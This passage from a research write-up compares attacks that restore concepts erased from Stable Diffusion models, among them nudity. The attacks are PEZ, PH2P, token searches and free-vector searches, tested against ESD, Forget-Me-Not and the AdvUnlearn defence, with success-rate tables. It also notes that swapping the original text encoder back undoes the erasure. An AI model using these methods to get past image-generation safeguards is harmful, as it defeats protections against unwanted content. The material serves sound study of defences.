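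### PEZ on a hardened model

Zhang and colleagues tested PEZ against their defence, AdvUnlearn. In each of 1,000 rounds, they search for a soft prefix that restores the concept, then adjust the text encoder's weights so that the prefix no longer works. A second term in the training loss keeps the model's predictions unchanged for a set of 243 ordinary prompts. They do not change the image model.

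For each of four objects, they used 50 prompts that reliably produced the object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an image classifier as the judge. The table gives the success rates on the hardened model:

| Search | Church | Parachute | Tench (a fish) | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ: tokens, matched to a picture in CLIP | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PH2P: tokens, through a diffusion model | 4% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
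| Added tokens, through the erased model | 6% | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| Free vectors | 36% | 48% | 24% | 44% |

Out of 200 attempts, PEZ succeeded in 3, the search through the erased model in 16, and free vectors in 76. The gap between tokens and free vectors is largest on the hardened model because it still responds to vectors that nobody can type as a prompt.

The PEZ figures are hard to interpret, however. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the same strings produce a church in the unmodified model, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with erasure. PEZ also optimised the strings to match a picture rather than a phrase, presumably using an ordinary CLIP model. The hardened model has a different text encoder, so it may encode the strings differently.

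The search through the diffusion model restored the church in 60% of cases after ESD and 6% after AdvUnlearn. The corresponding rates were 58% and 14% for the parachute, 48% and 4% for the tench, and 26% and 8% for the garbage truck. Forget-Me-Not did worst on the church, which the search restored in 96% of cases. According to *EMMA* (2025), this method pushes the attention on the concept's name towards zero. The result would make sense if the end rows still carried information about the church.

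Much of the gain seems to come from editing the text encoder. On nudity, the search through the diffusion model succeeded 73% of the time against ordinary ESD, and 65% when Zhang and colleagues applied their AdvUnlearn training to the image model. ESD on the text encoder, without this extra training, cut the rate to 3.5% but badly degraded ordinary pictures, raising FID (measured here against real photographs) from the original model's 16.7 to 59.1. AdvUnlearn on the text encoder had a rate of 21% and an FID of 19.3, so the extra training helped mainly by keeping the model usable.

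Zhang and colleagues point out that the hardened encoder can also be used in other models. It lowered the rate for nudity from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper, a less similar model. Anyone who runs the hardened model at home can also put the original encoder back and then generate an erased concept, such as "church", by typing its name.
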